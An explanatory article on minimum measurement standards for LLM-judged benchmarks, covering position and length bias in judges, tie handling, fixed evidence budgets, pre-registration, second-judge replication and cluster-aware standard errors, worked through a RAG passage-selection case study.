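# Minimum measurement standards for benchmarks scored by LLM judges

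## What an LLM-judged benchmark measures and what the proposed standard requires

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. If every question has one right answer, a short program can mark the answers. But many questions people ask a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) have no single right answer, and human readers are slow and expensive. So researchers often have another language model, the LLM judge, score the answers or choose the better of two. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating language models.

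An LLM-judged benchmark usually produces a claim like "system A beat system B 58% of the time, and the difference is statistically significant". In May 2026, Chacón Sartori and García argued in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that such results are more fragile than they look. They proposed a minimum standard with four components: fixed budgets, pre-registration with a deviation log, cluster-aware inference and replication with a second judge. Each component guards against a particular mistake, and the mistakes are easiest to see by following one comparison from start to finish.

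### From a question to a win rate

Systems A and B answer the same question from the benchmark. A program pastes the question and both answers into a prompt, leaves out the systems' names, and asks the judge which answer is better. The judge replies with a letter or, if the prompt allows it, calls a tie. The program looks up which system the letter stood for, adds a win to that system's tally and moves on to the next question.

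The order in which an LLM judge sees two answers can change its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs judge pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. These pairs were hard to judge because the summaries were matched in length and nearly paraphrases of each other, and the researchers think judges rely on position when little else distinguishes the summaries. Letting the judges answer "Equal" and making them reason through separate criteria first reduced the disagreement between orders by 44–65%.

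The effect was smaller with other judges and other material. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot answers, again in both orders, and measured how far one slot's share of wins differed from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.013 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.192 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen as the judge, one slot won about 69% of the time.

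The easy remedy is to shuffle the order of the answers for each question. This stops position from favouring either system on average, but it doesn't remove the verdicts that position decided. Suppose the content of the answers decides a judge's verdict on 80% of pairs, and A wins 60% of those, while the judge picks whichever answer comes first on the other 20%. Random order gives each system half of that 20%, so A's expected win rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The difference between the systems shrinks a little and the result gets noisier.

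The remedy that takes more computation is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this with five judges and 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. They counted a win only if the judge chose the same system in both orders, and counted every other result as a tie. The share of battles with the same outcome in both orders ranged from 78.5% to 89.4%, depending on the judge. Chacón Sartori and García judged each pair only once, in random order.

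Then there are the ties. Write *W* for A's wins, *L* for its losses and *T* for the ties. Chacón Sartori and García leave ties out of the denominator, so their win rate is

*W* / (*W* + *L*).

Han and Kim count each tie as half a win for both sides, which gives

(*W* + *T*/2) / (*W* + *L* + *T*).

*LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, uses the same half-win rule and also counts a judge's reply as a tie if it is still unreadable after one retry. The choice of rule can change the size of a lead but not who is ahead. With 60 wins, 40 losses and 100 ties, A scores 60% if ties are excluded and 55% if they count as half-wins. Scores of 58% in two different papers may therefore represent rather different margins.

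The final score measures how often one judge, under one prompt, preferred A's answers to B's on this set of questions. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) distinguish between validity, which is whether the judge's criteria for a good answer match what people care about, and measurement, which is whether the way researchers collect and combine the verdicts recovers the judge's conclusions. A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still fail on validity. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B reproduced their own verdicts almost exactly from run to run but had the strongest slot preferences of the group.

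Measurement can go wrong even with a good judge. Li and Ding had models accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another in a single prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection but 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. They prove that under this kind of carry-over, shuffling and averaging can give a biased comparison between two groups of items, and that collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the bias. Pairwise designs mostly avoid this problem, because a judge that sees one pair per prompt has no earlier verdict to react to. They have other measurement problems, and most of the proposed standard deals with measurement. Only the second judge bears on validity, and only indirectly, since two models may share a taste that human readers lack.

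### The statistical terms

Suppose A wins 15 of 20 decided comparisons. If the judge had no overall preference between the systems, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and a fair coin lands heads 15 or more times in 20 about 2.1% of the time. That figure, 0.021, is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference. Calculating it this way is called a binomial test. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

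People often misread a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, an error that Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) single out in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*. The 0.021 above doesn't mean there is a 2.1% chance that A and B are equally good. A more important caution for benchmarks is that a small p-value marks the data as unusual only if every assumption behind the calculation holds, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains.

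The binomial test assumes that the tosses are independent. If the 20 questions came from four passages, five questions to a passage, and whichever system handled a passage better won all five, A's 15 wins would amount to winning three passages out of four. A fair coin gives three or more heads in four tosses 31% of the time, so the 15 wins would be close to no evidence that A is better. Questions that share a source, topic or passage form a cluster. Real clusters are rarely so extreme, but whenever results within a cluster are positively correlated, the binomial p-value is too small.

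The 0.021 is also a one-sided p-value, because it counts only results in A's favour. A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, so it also counts the cases where A wins five or fewer, which doubles the p-value to 0.041. A one-sided test is fair when the researchers committed to a direction before they saw any results, but picking the direction afterwards halves the p-value without justification.

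Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the history of the term "Bonferroni correction", gives the standard example of five tests at 0.05, which together carry up to a 25% chance of at least one false positive. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five is run at 0.01 and the overall risk is at most 5%. With four tests the threshold is 0.0125, and A's 15 wins out of 20 no longer pass. The guarantee holds even when the tests overlap, as they do when the same system's answers appear in two comparisons. However, the correction also makes the tests miss real differences more often, and critics have long called it too conservative.

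This arithmetic works only if the number of tests is counted correctly, which requires knowing which tests the researchers planned. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed before the researchers saw the results, while an exploratory analysis is one they chose or changed afterwards. Suppose a team plans to test whether A beats B over a whole benchmark, finds no difference, and then notices that A did very well on chemistry. The chemistry result might be real, but if the benchmark covers ten independent topics and the team would have reported any of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The result is therefore a hypothesis to test in the next study.

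Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, apply this distinction to studies that compare computational methods, as benchmark papers do. After surveying 115 articles in biostatistics, they argue that most such research is exploratory, even when presented as confirmatory. They object that readers often can't tell which kind they are reading, but they don't consider exploratory research inferior.

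### The four components

The proposal first requires fixed budgets, meaning that every system under comparison gets the same candidate material, amount of evidence, cap on answer length and generation settings. This is to avoid crediting a method for an advantage that came from something else, such as having more text to work with. Length is an obvious possible source of such an advantage. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs before the researchers enforced a common length and 57% afterward.

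Cluster-aware inference is significance testing that accounts for correlated results among questions in the same cluster. It addresses the false confidence in the four-passage example. When there are few enough clusters, the proposal adds an exact check called the sign-flip test. This test reverses the direction of whole clusters' results in every possible combination and counts how often the outcome is as strong as the real one.

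Pre-registration is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, design and planned analysis, made before the results can be known. The accompanying deviation log lists every later departure from that plan, with its date and the reason for it. Together they stop exploratory findings from being presented as confirmatory. Schubert and colleagues, writing about psychology, treat deviations as normal and warn that pre-registration doesn't make a poor analysis good.

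Second-judge replication means having a different judge model score the same answers and checking whether the conclusion holds. It protects against results that reflect how one particular model scores.

Chacón Sartori and García claim that their contribution is running all four components together in one controlled comparison and showing how the conclusions change. They say the components are not individually new. Pre-registration with a log comes from social science, and econometricians routinely report cluster-aware tests next to simpler ones.

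### The test case

The comparison comes from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a RAG system, a search step pulls relevant passages from a document collection, and a language model writes its answer from them. Much of the answer's quality depends on which passages the model receives, especially for "multi-hop" questions, which require it to combine several sources. Most questions in this study asked how two things differ in some respect, so a good answer needed evidence about both.

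The collection held 687 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 341 in computer science and machine learning and 346 in materials science. The questions covered 10 combinations of subfields in each field, five well populated and five sparse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 questions for each combination, or 200 per field and 400 in all. The questions in each field form 10 clusters, because questions from one combination draw on the same small set of papers.

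For every question, the search step took the 100 passages whose numerical representations lay closest to the question's. A selector then chose which of these to keep, up to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-5.4-mini wrote an answer of at most 300 tokens from the chosen evidence, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers in pairs. Only the selector was supposed to vary, and there were four:

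- Greedy takes the passages most similar to the question until the budget is full.
- MMR (maximal marginal relevance) does much the same but penalises passages that resemble the ones it has already taken.
- BM25 is a classic search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight.
- GADMEC, the authors' own method, evolves a selection. It starts from 20 candidate sets of passages, scores them, recombines the better ones, and repeats this for up to 50 generations.

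GADMEC's scoring formula rewards relevance, variety and coherence, but its largest weight (0.40) goes to covering the sub-questions that GPT-5.4-mini identifies in each question. GADMEC therefore has help from a language model that the other selectors lack, and the token budget does not account for it. This help may be small. Removing that part of the formula did not change the win rate against Greedy in computer science and lowered it by 3.1 percentage points in materials science.

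The authors registered four hypotheses in advance: that GADMEC would win more than half of its decided comparisons against Greedy, and against MMR, in each of the two fields. They planned one-sided tests with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. GADMEC came out ahead in all four. Its win rates against Greedy were 57.4% in computer science and 58.9% in materials science, and against MMR they were 60.1% and 61.7%. (BM25, the decades-old word-matching formula, beat GADMEC in both fields, but that comparison was not among the four.)

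Chacón Sartori and García report that all four results look significant under a binomial test, but only one, GADMEC against MMR in computer science, remains significant under cluster-aware inference. If so, most of what a reader would conclude from the paper depends on the choice of test. The registered plan already called for a cluster-aware test, so the binomial result is hypothetical and illustrates what a less careful paper would have reported.

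The paper's drop from four significant results to one seems to compare counts at two different thresholds. After allowing for clusters, one of the four results passed the strict 0.0125 threshold and two more passed the ordinary 0.05. The paper gives no binomial p-values, but the weakest binomial result, 57.4% on at most 200 questions, works out at a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, which passes 0.05 but not 0.0125. Allowing for clusters therefore reduces the count from four to three at the ordinary threshold, and from at most three to one at the strict threshold. The choice of test still has a real effect, but a smaller one than "four to one" suggests.

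Of the standard's four components, cluster-aware inference is the only one for which the paper compares results with and without it. The paper reports a direct test of fixed budgets as well, but every system in the main comparison had the same budget, and the study included no version with unequal budgets. The study also kept a registration and a log, and it used a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed on the direction of all six comparisons it re-judged. The paper doesn't claim that pre-registration changed its conclusions, and it notes that nobody can remove pre-registration from a finished study to see what would have happened without it.

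## Fixed budgets: holding evidence and answer length equal

In the test case, the fixed budget was a shared pool of 100 passages per question, 2,000 tokens of evidence and 300 tokens of answer. Chacón Sartori and García gave the answering model the same prompt every time, set its temperature to 0 and fixed its random seed to keep everything except the evidence as constant as possible between answers.

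With these limits, a selector can't score higher by starting from better candidates or by passing on more text. But BM25 normally searches a whole collection, and here it could only rank passages that a similarity search had already picked out. The study therefore compares only ways of choosing from a given pool, and a complete BM25 search system might do better or worse.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses "budget" in a different sense, to mean the total number of calls to the judge. A judge often scores the same answer differently from call to call, so the paper's method gives more calls to the answers whose scores vary most. With *B* calls in total, answer *i* gets roughly *B*σ*ᵢ*² / Σσ*ⱼ*² of them, where σ*ᵢ*² is the variance of its scores. The method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half the calls. This makes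 scores more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair if one system had more evidence to work with.

Benchmarks can also equalise computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of "thinking tokens" (tokens spent on intermediate reasoning) and found that the single agents did at least as well. A limit on evidence does not account for these tokens.

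Finally, researchers can correct for length after the judging. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, credits Dubois and colleagues (2024) with introducing length-controlled win rates for the AlpacaEval benchmark. This method uses a statistical model of how length sways the judge to estimate how often a system would have won if both answers had been equally long. It works on finished results and costs almost nothing, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

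### Why unequal limits mislead

One reason to fix budgets is that many judges favour longer answers. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in RAG. They ran LightRAG, which retrieves from a graph of entities and relations, twice on the same questions and asked a judge to compare the two sets of answers. Neither run should have been better, but a gap of 25 tokens, on answers of about 200, could push the two win rates more than 50 points apart, even after they cancelled out the effect of answer order.

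Not every judge behaves like this. Soumik wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's figure is a net six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers, but it does suggest that Claude lacks Llama's strong preference for longer ones. The test case used a much newer Claude model as its judge, so these results may not apply to it.

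A preference for length also does little harm if all the systems write at similar length. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, found a significant preference for longer speech in every judge it tested, but the ranking of systems held. The preference mostly affected near-ties, and no system benefited from it consistently. It becomes a problem when one method's answers are systematically longer, which is quite likely if that method also retrieves more text.

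Unequal amounts of evidence can also distort a ranking. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) compared systems that store scientific papers and retrieve from them to answer questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring the answers out of 10. With no limit on retrieval, a system called Graphiti led with 8.04, but it returned about 2.55 million characters per question, against 21,000 for a simple RAG system that scored 7.22. With a target of 30,000 characters each, Graphiti fell to last place with 5.27, while simple RAG scored 7.25.

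The researchers attribute Graphiti's lead entirely to the volume of text, which goes a bit too far. To fit the limit, they switched off its retrieval of full papers, leaving only short facts from its graph. Graphiti therefore lost its best kind of evidence as well as most of its text, and nobody tested a version that returned the best 30,000 characters of the original papers. The experiment does show that Graphiti's score without the limit was not evidence that the graph helped.

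*SmartSearch* (2026) separates the two effects more cleanly. It replaced the model that ranks retrieved passages with a larger one and gained 3.9 percentage points on a test of conversational memory, but the change also let more text through. In a comparison at a fixed budget, the larger model accounted for 63% of the gain and the extra text for 37%. Reporting only the total would therefore have overstated the model's contribution by more than half.

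### How equal the test case really was

Chacón Sartori and García equalised the amount of evidence. Across all four selectors and both fields, the median ranged from 1,973 to 1,987 tokens, about 99% of the limit.

Answer length is harder to equalise, because a cap only stops answers from getting too long. Under the same cap, one system can average 150 tokens and another 280. Asking for a particular length doesn't solve this. When Zarei and colleagues requested a word count, the share of first drafts within 10% of it ranged from 7% to 60%, depending on the model. They got compliance only by counting the words with a program and sending drafts back, up to 100 times, with a note of how far off each one was.

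A length cap can itself introduce bias by cutting answers off. All five of Soumik's judges correctly preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time. If one selector's evidence leads the model to write more, the cap will cut off more of that selector's answers, and the judge will mark them down. Chacón Sartori and García don't report how many answers hit the 300-token limit.

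They did check whether length explained GADMEC's lead over Greedy. The planned check kept only pairs whose answers were within 200 characters of each other. They then varied that width as an exploratory analysis. GADMEC's win rates were:

| Largest difference in answer length | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 44.8% | 54.8% |
| 100 characters | 50.9% | 58.7% |
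| 150 characters | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| 200 characters (planned) | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 300 characters | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| 400 characters | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |

In computer science, GADMEC's lead disappears among answers of similar length, while in materials science most of it remains. The lead may therefore come from length in computer science and from substance in materials science. Chacón Sartori and García suggest something like this, though they label it exploratory.

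The samples are too small to support even that much. The published rates correspond to 48 wins in 96 matched pairs for computer science (95% confidence interval 39.8% to 60.4%) and 60 in 107 for materials science (46.4% to 65.2%). Each interval contains both 50% and the field's original win rate, so the data are compatible with length explaining all of the lead or none of it.

The planned width is also rather large. Two hundred characters is about 45 tokens of English, nearly twice the gap that swayed the judge in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. GADMEC had the longer answer in 63 of the 107 matched pairs in materials science. If the judge picked the longer answer 74% of the time regardless of quality, as Zarei and colleagues' judges did before length control, GADMEC would win 0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 44 ≈ 58 of the 107, or 54%, without being any better. That would account for most of its lead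 over 50%, since it actually won 56.1%. The narrowest band would be the cleanest test, but it necessarily contains the fewest pairs.

### When length is a result of better evidence

A deeper problem with matching on length is that it can remove real differences in evidence quality. If GADMEC finds evidence about both of the things a question compares and Greedy finds evidence about only one, the model can cover more with GADMEC's evidence and will probably write a longer answer. A judge that prefers this answer because it is more complete is scoring correctly. Comparing only answers of similar length excludes many of the cases where GADMEC's evidence was better and leaves questions on which the two selectors did about equally well.

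The drop to 50.0% in computer science could mean either that the judge was rewarding length for its own sake or that matching the lengths removed a real advantage. GADMEC's win rate on the remaining computer science pairs, where the lengths differed more, works out to roughly 65%, which fits both explanations equally well.

To isolate the effect of answer length, researchers would have to change the length while leaving the evidence alone. Zeng and colleagues did roughly this. They worried that a uniform limit would damage answers that needed more room, so they let both systems write freely, then had the system with the shorter answer rewrite it from the same evidence to match the longer one's length. They aimed for a gap of at most 10 words and discarded the 15% of pairs that never met that target.

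With this protocol, LightRAG's win rate over plain RAG on a set of agriculture textbooks was 39.1%, and plain RAG came out ahead. LightRAG's developers had reported a win rate of 66.7%. The reversal can't be attributed to length matching alone, because Zeng and colleagues also changed the questions, judged both answer orders, repeated the trials and allowed ties, which lower both systems' win rates. They didn't measure how much each change contributed.

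Rewriting to a common length forces a system with little material to pad its answer, and Zarei and colleagues warn that repeated revision can change a summary's content. Still, in the test case, regenerating both answers to a common length from the evidence already selected would have been a better check than matching. If GADMEC still won, length alone could not be the reason. If it didn't, the reader would at least know that its advantage depended on answer length.

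### What BM25 won under the same budget

BM25 beat GADMEC in both fields. In materials science, GADMEC won 39.2% of the decided comparisons. Both selectors supplied nearly the same amount of text, about 2,000 tokens, so BM25 can't have won by supplying more.

BM25 may still have won partly because its answers were longer. The length-matched analysis compared GADMEC only with Greedy, and in one logged BM25 win, Chacón Sartori and García describe GADMEC's answer as "correct but terser". Their concern that answer length may have contributed to GADMEC's wins also applies to its losses.

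They then built a hybrid by adding a BM25 score to GADMEC's formula with a weight of 0.3, without changing the other weights. The hybrid beat the original GADMEC 63.5% of the time in both fields, and beat Greedy 69.3% of the time in computer science and 65.7% in materials science. It beat BM25 57.0% of the time in computer science but only 43.7% in materials science. Before judging, the researchers wrote down a predicted range for each of these six results, and they report that five "met or exceeded" the prediction. Of those five, one fell inside its range and four came out higher, so the hybrid worked better than they expected, but their forecasts weren't very accurate.

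Other work supports combining the two kinds of search. Sheverev and colleagues added BM25 to the similarity search in three systems. On a collection of papers about Transformers, the architecture behind most LLMs, the systems' scores rose by 0.25 to 0.50 points at the largest budget. The researchers think exact word matching helps there because the papers are full of distinctive names. On their other collection the gains were smaller, and some scores fell. In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) started with BM25 and added similarity search. Accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, rose by 6.36 points on average across six models, and by 9.29 with a re-ranking step.

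Fixed budgets make the comparisons in a study fairer, but the BM25 result also shows that they can't make up for leaving out a competing method. Without BM25, the new method would have come first every time, despite the paper's careful controls.

### Work the token limit doesn't count

The evidence limit does not account for the help GADMEC gets from a language model or for its search, which can score around 1,000 sets of passages per question, while Greedy and BM25 rank the passages only once.

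The extra searching doesn't seem to produce wins by itself. When Chacón Sartori and García replaced the scoring formula with random numbers and kept the search machinery, the win rate against Greedy fell to 42.9% in computer science and 37.2% in materials science. So the formula matters, and their comparison is a reasonable way to judge which selector makes the best use of 2,000 tokens. Someone choosing a system to run would also want to know how much computation the selection takes.

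In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, an agent that explored files step by step beat BM25 on the smallest collections, where it used 39 times as many tokens per query. BM25 overtook it once the collection reached about 10 million tokens. If the researchers had capped only the final evidence, the results would not have shown the 39-fold difference in token use.

When it is unclear what counts as an equal budget, researchers can run the comparison under two definitions. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) first gave a team of agents and a single agent the same total number of model calls, and the team did no better. It then gave both the same number of attempts at the task, which let the team use two to three times as much computation, and the two tied at 0.739. The conclusion is the same under both definitions, so readers don't have to decide which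 one is fair.

### One budget or several

Chacón Sartori and García tested only one evidence limit, 2,000 tokens, and a different one might have changed the results. If the limit were large enough to hold all 100 passages, the selectors would pass on nearly the same text and their differences would mostly disappear. Careful selection must matter most at some smaller size, but there's no reason to think that size is 2,000 tokens. In *SmartSearch*, about 2,000 words was close to the best budget on one benchmark, while results on another improved with 4,000.

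Model rankings can change with the search budget. McCleary and Ghawaly capped the number of searches each model could make and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers against a reference. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini led DeepSeek V3 by 66.4% to 61.0% with one search, trailed by 78.2% to 80.5% with three, and led again with no cap. With fewer than 540 questions, the gap at three searches could be noise. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini's clear lead with one search would not have appeared in a test that allowed only three.

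*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) reports larger reversals on problems with exact answers, scored without a judge. On school mathematics with a 256-token limit on answers, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS had the highest score of the four models, 92.3%. Part of this change reflects whether models finished in time, because answers that hit the limit counted as wrong. On competition mathematics at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS had the highest overall score, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems that all four models finished.

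A very tight budget can therefore produce a reversal that means little. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed Tran and Kiela's results and found that debate between several agents beat a single agent by 0.077 at 100 thinking tokens, fell slightly behind at 500, and stayed behind up to 10,000. The 100-token limit cut off both systems' reasoning, and nobody would use a budget that small.

A claim that one method beats another is much stronger when their ranking stays the same across a wide range of token limits. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) compared a simple method called DOS RAG with RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries, at six limits from 1,500 to 40,000 tokens. DOS RAG scored higher at all six, as measured by word overlap with reference answers. The paper also reports how many tokens each method used, which was only 35,000 to 37,000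 at the 40,000 limit.

Reporting actual use matters because systems can miss their target lengths. In Sheverev and colleagues' study, a system called Hindsight returned about 19,000 characters at every setting. At the 10,000-character target, it had nearly twice as much text as simple RAG and the top score among systems without BM25. At 50,000, it fell well behind. Without the actual lengths, readers could conclude from these scores that Hindsight excels when space is short.

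Chacón Sartori and García could have measured a budget curve for the test case by repeating the four main comparisons at, say, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. This would have cost less than the €82 or so they spent judging every condition in the study.

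## Why related questions are not independent evidence

In the test case, each field's 200 questions form 10 clusters of 20. If GADMEC finds a good passage in one of the papers behind a cluster, it may win several of the 20 questions for the same reason. How much this weakens the evidence depends on the size of the clusters and how closely the results within each one agree.

### Counting the independent evidence

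The usual measure of that agreement is the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ (rho). It is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters rather than within them. It is 0 when the results on two questions from the same cluster are no more alike than those on any other two, and 1 when every question in a cluster has the same result.

Suppose each cluster holds *m* questions and each result has variance σ². If the results were independent, their sum would have variance *m*σ². With correlation, each result also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the *m* − 1 others, so the variance of the sum becomes *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

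design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

A model might have a win rate of 58% on 10 clusters of 20 questions. The standard error of a win rate is roughly how far it would typically be from its long-run value if researchers repeated the study with new questions. Researchers usually treat a lead over 50% as statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors.

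| | Design effect | Effective questions | Standard error | Lead over 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent questions | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.3 |
| ρ = 0.05 | 1.95 | 103 | 4.9 points | 1.6 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 4.8 | 42 | 7.6 points | 1.0 |

Someone reading through the results wouldn't notice a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, yet it halves the effective sample size. Writing more questions for the same clusters doesn't help much. With 10 clusters and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50.

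The variation in win rates between combinations gives a rough estimate of the correlation in the test case. Chacón Sartori and García report a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, but 20 independent questions, each with a 58% chance of a win, would produce 11 points by chance alone. The excess implies a ρ of about 0.01 and a design effect of about 1.2, so the clustering was probably mild. Ten clusters are too few to be sure, though, and a standard deviation of 12 points is compatible with any ρ from zero to about 0.15.

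### Standard errors that allow for clusters

The design effect formula assumes clusters of equal size and needs an estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a formula from the social sciences that avoids both requirements by working directly from the question scores. If *sᵢ* is the score on question *i*, *s̄* the average score and *n* the number of questions, then

clustered SE = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) ].

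SE is the ordinary standard error, √(Var(*s*)/*n*). The sum runs over every pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. A pair's product is positive and increases the error when both scores are on the same side of the average, and it is negative and reduces the error when they are on opposite sides. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to SE. The formula omits pairs from different clusters because it treats clusters as independent.

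In the earlier example, A won all five questions on each of three passages and lost all five on the fourth. The ordinary standard error of A's 75% win rate is about 10 points, but the clustered standard error is about 22 points, the same as for a 75% win rate on four independent questions.

Miller has a further formula for comparing two systems on the same questions. Let *dᵢ* be A's score on question *i* minus B's. The paired standard error is √(Var(*d*)/*n*), and it is usually smaller than the error from treating the two scores as separate measurements, because

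Var(*d*) = Var(*s*_A) + Var(*s*_B) − 2 Cov(*s*_A, *s*_B).

If the systems tend to find the same questions hard, the covariance is positive and the shared difficulty drops out. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by half. The version that allows for clusters is

paired clustered SE = (1/*n*) √[ Σ (*dᵢ* − *d̄*)(*dⱼ* − *d̄*) ],

where the sum again covers pairs within a cluster but now includes each question paired with itself, so the ordinary variance is already inside it.

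An LLM judge that sees both answers at once produces the difference directly. If a win for A counts as +1, a loss counts as −1 and ties are left out, the win rate is (1 + *d̄*)/2, and its standard error is half that of *d̄*. Chacón Sartori and García justify the cluster-aware component by noting that some clusters may be easier, harder or more favourable to one method. Only the last of these should cause a clustering problem for a pairwise win rate, since a topic that is hard for both systems does not.

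### How large the correction is in practice

Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 school math problems, each in 10 languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
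| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. DROP's is about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions are equivalent to around 1,000 independent ones. DROP and RACE-H differ partly because DROP has 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has three, but cluster size can't explain the whole difference. If clusters within each benchmark were equal in size, the ratios would imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. Two reading benchmarks with the same structure can therefore need very different corrections, and no one could have told from their descriptions which needed the larger one.

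*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) later found a similarly wide range. It repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of a mathematics question from a single template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The intra-cluster correlation was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, where systems fix bugs in 12 software repositories, the typical correlation was only 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about the same precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

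These figures each describe one system's score, marked without an LLM judge, so they probably overstate the problem for pairwise comparisons. Adjusting for task difficulty reduced Qiu's SWE-bench figure to 0.012. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.001 in the paired differences between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects.

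Because an average subject has about 859 questions, even a ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of nearly 1.9. For some pairs of models, the correlation was much higher. Separating the models ranked fourth and fifth would take 432 questions if questions were independent, but 13,621 after the cluster correction, more than the benchmark contains. With the correction, the benchmark could not separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs, up from four.

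Clustered standard errors rely on a large-sample approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that they fail in small evaluations, and that a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters did better.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a larger figure. In two applications, rating the safety of chatbot answers and the ideology of text, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what a typical paper would report. Most of the missing uncertainty came from the choice of judge and prompt, so it would be a mistake to cite this result as evidence about related questions. In the safety data, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%.

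Clustering the questions can't reveal errors caused by the judge's biases. If one judge scores everything, all the verdicts share those biases, and in that sense the whole study is a single cluster. In Messing's simulations with Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average across judges and prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 battles. Coverage fell further as battles were added, because the intervals kept narrowing around one judge's result. This is a good argument for the standard's second judge, but it doesn't affect whether to cluster questions.

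Software now makes the question-level correction easy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that reads a table of results by question. Its cluster function builds a confidence interval by resampling whole clusters rather than single questions. But the library's main comparison function uses a permutation test that reverses each question's result separately, so its p-value is too small when questions are clustered. The paper's demonstration, a ranking of nine models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, also had to treat questions as independent because the models' published results gave only overall accuracy. No software can correct for clusters unless benchmark papers release results by question with cluster labels.

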